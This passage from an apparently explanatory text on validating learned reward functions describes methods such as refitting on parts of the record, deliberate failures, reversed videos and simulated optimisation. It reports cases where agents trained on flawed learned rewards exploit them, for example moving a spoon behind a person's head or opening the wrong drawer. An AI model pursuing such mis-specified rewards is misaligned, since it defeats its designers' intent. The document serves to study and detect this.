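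The judge should therefore see pairs in which ranking by a suspected habit and ranking by the likely aim give opposite results, such as a try with many yellow buoys far from the left bank and one with few buoys close to it. Even then, the test can't detect an unsuspected habit that doesn't vary within the chosen pairs, or a mistake about the player's aim that the judge shares.

### Refitting on parts of the record

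An observer without a judge can split the record into early, middle and late parts, learn a reward from each and look for weights that change sign. The weights change sign in the U-shaped record described earlier, because its first three stages and its last three give opposite rewards. If the learner's aim stayed the same, ranking by date must have failed in one part, but the test doesn't show which.

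Signs also change by chance. Suppose a player's skill rises by 0.2σ per attempt over 21 attempts, split into three parts of seven. Her results have about a one in seven chance of sloping downwards in any given part, and a 37% chance of doing so in at least one. To guard against this, the observer can shuffle the attempts within each part many times and refit. A change of sign deserves attention only if shuffling rarely produces weights as large as the original ones.

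This test cannot detect an error that stays the same across the record. The horn, for example, gets a positive weight in every part of the plateau, and a record that covers only a decline gives the wrong sign throughout.

Refitting without a suspected dip shows how much the reward depends on it. In the earlier record of nine attempts, leaving out the bad sixth one reduces the red buoy's large weight to zero, so the preference for red came from that attempt alone. The remaining attempts contain no evidence about red buoys, so the zero weight doesn't show that the player dislikes them.

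An observer who looks at the learned reward before choosing which attempts to remove can bias this test by accident, since some choice will often make the reward look more sensible. It is fairer to remove every block of a given length in turn and see how much each weight moves. Even this will miss a long decline. If a player touches fewer yellow buoys on every attempt, the buoys will look bad whichever block is left out.

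### Good early attempts and bad late ones

In most records of practice, good attempts tend to be late and bad ones early, so a learned reward can rank attempts well by recognising either quality or date. To find out which it recognises, the observer can ask the player to fail on purpose while otherwise playing as she does now, which produces attempts that are late but bad. The observer can also test the reward on the best early attempts in the record, if a judge can pick them out.

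The earlier reward gave 0.85 per yellow buoy and 2.20 for each boat length closer to the left bank. Under it, an early try with eight yellow buoys, well away from the bank, scores 6.8, while a late try with no buoys, five boat lengths closer, scores 11. One such comparison is enough to show that the reward is unsafe to use.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, extended T-REX to produce many rewards that fit the ranking, which shows how uncertain a predicted return is. In the Atari game Seaquest, a policy that did nothing got a high predicted return, and adding one ranked example of doing nothing corrected the problem. That example then becomes training data, so the observer needs a new bad attempt for the next test.

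Deliberate failures cover only the mistakes that someone has thought of. A player who steers onto the rocks on purpose may also look quite different from one who fails by accident, and a reward might give a low score to the first but not the second.

### When motion has no effect or progress is lost

In 2026, several groups published tests of whether robot reward models respond when an attempt goes wrong partway through. In a recording from Nie and colleagues, a robot lifts a banana, drops it beside the plate and leaves it there. A sound estimate of progress should be lower at the end than when the robot was holding the banana.

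Liang and colleagues tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. Some of the failures looked much like successes, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper or putting an object in the wrong place. They counted how often a model's final score for such a failure was at least as high as its median score for completed attempts at the same task. Among 34 failures, this happened 3% of the time for the best model they report and 72% for the worst.

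In seven attempts, the robot achieved part of the task and then undid it, which gave 66 moments at which the score should have fallen. One model lowered its score at 68% of these moments, but it also did so at about a third of all moments. Another, RoboReward, did not lower its score at any of the 66, although its value-order correlation was 0.81. Seven attempts are too few to rank the models reliably, but they show that a model's scores can follow the order of frames well and still not fall when progress is lost.

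Overall accuracy can hide this fault because progress usually rises. In Liang and colleagues' videos, 90% of the changes were rises. A control that always output "rising" beat half of the specialised single-camera models on a measure that weights rises and falls equally. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) avoids the problem by testing separately whether a model's score drops and recovers around a retry. It uses value-order correlation only for successes without mistakes.

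Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, played recordings backwards to find scores that rise with time whatever the robot does. They also compared robots that corrected a mistake with robots that tried and failed. Models that tracked forward progress well could still respond poorly when the task went backwards, and even strong models struggled to recognise an effective recovery. Playing a video backwards cannot test a reward like T-REX's, because the sum of the state rewards is the same in both directions.

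Liang and colleagues examined attempts in which progress fell or the task remained unfinished. They found that 17 of the 27 models followed elapsed time more closely than the true state of the task in most of these attempts. An observer with a record of practice can similarly check whether the learned returns follow the attempt number more closely than they follow a judge's scores. If they do, the reward is probably tracking a habit. The comparison won't help if the player improved steadily, since the judge's scores will then follow the attempt number too.

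### Optimising the reward in simulation

All of these tests use behaviour already recorded or chosen. A machine that maximises the reward will search for behaviour that scores higher, and may find some that is very different from anything tested. The most demanding test is therefore to train a machine on the reward in a simulation, where it can do no harm, and watch what it does.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues took an expert policy for each of three simulated robot tasks, added varying amounts of noise and recorded 324 attempts. They used the true reward to correctly label the better attempt in all 52,326 pairs. They then learned a reward from these labels, tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other attempts and trained a new agent on it.

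| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A bad agent could also result from poor training, so Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score agents trained on the true one. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave higher scores to the worse agents. In the reaching task, it correctly ranked a robot that folded its arm below one that touched the target, but it ranked the spinning robot described earlier, which also folded its arm, above both. In the feeding task, most attempts approached the mouth from the front, and the reward learner did not distinguish getting closer to the mouth from moving in that direction. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind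 the head.

These failures happened with perfect labels. When a simulated judge made random errors in fewer than 3% of pairs, accuracy on held-out pairs stayed at least as high, but the resulting agents were far worse. Labels based on dates usually contain more errors than that, and the errors often share a cause.

The obvious fixes did not help much. Penalising the agent for straying from the training data made its performance worse, and its performance was still poor after 50 rounds of adding correct preferences about its new behaviour. The results were better for HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With enough data, the learned reward there roughly agreed with the true one.

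Checking that the machine succeeds more often isn't enough. When Luo and colleagues trained a policy on Robometer's scores in the drawer task, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which it failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. With the simulator's own measure of success as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance.

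They explain this with a simple rule. When training is gentle, a type of behaviour becomes more common if its average reward exceeds that of the behaviour it could replace. Opening the wrong drawer earned an average reward of 0.61, slightly less than success at 0.64 but much more than the overall average of 0.32. Training therefore made both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common, in place of attempts that achieved little.

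The rule also provides a test that takes less work, because the observer can apply it before any training. In the harbour game, a machine could imitate the player's recent tries while a judge marks the ones that go wrong in a particular way, such as by touching red buoys. If those tries score above the machine's average, optimising the reward will probably produce more of them. Luo and colleagues used the rule to make correct predictions in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. But the test covers only mistakes that the judge can name and that the machine already makes, so it would have missed the spinning arm.

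*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) looks for unfamiliar mistakes in a learned reward by generating behaviour that scores highly and showing it to a person before any agent acts on the reward. In a navigation task, this made the reward model much less likely to rate a neutral or unsafe state as good. Other methods produced rewards that favoured continuing past the goal.

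A simulation can miss a fault in the learned reward if it keeps the coincidences of the original record. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and an agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Telling the two apart requires moving the coin. An observer who suspects that the boat player's reward favours the left bank should likewise put the yellow buoys near the right bank.

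Good behaviour in the simulation doesn't prove that the reward is correct either. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward from a robot progress model can improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully. If the simulated harbour has no red buoys, a machine could play perfectly even if its reward wrongly values red buoys above yellow ones.
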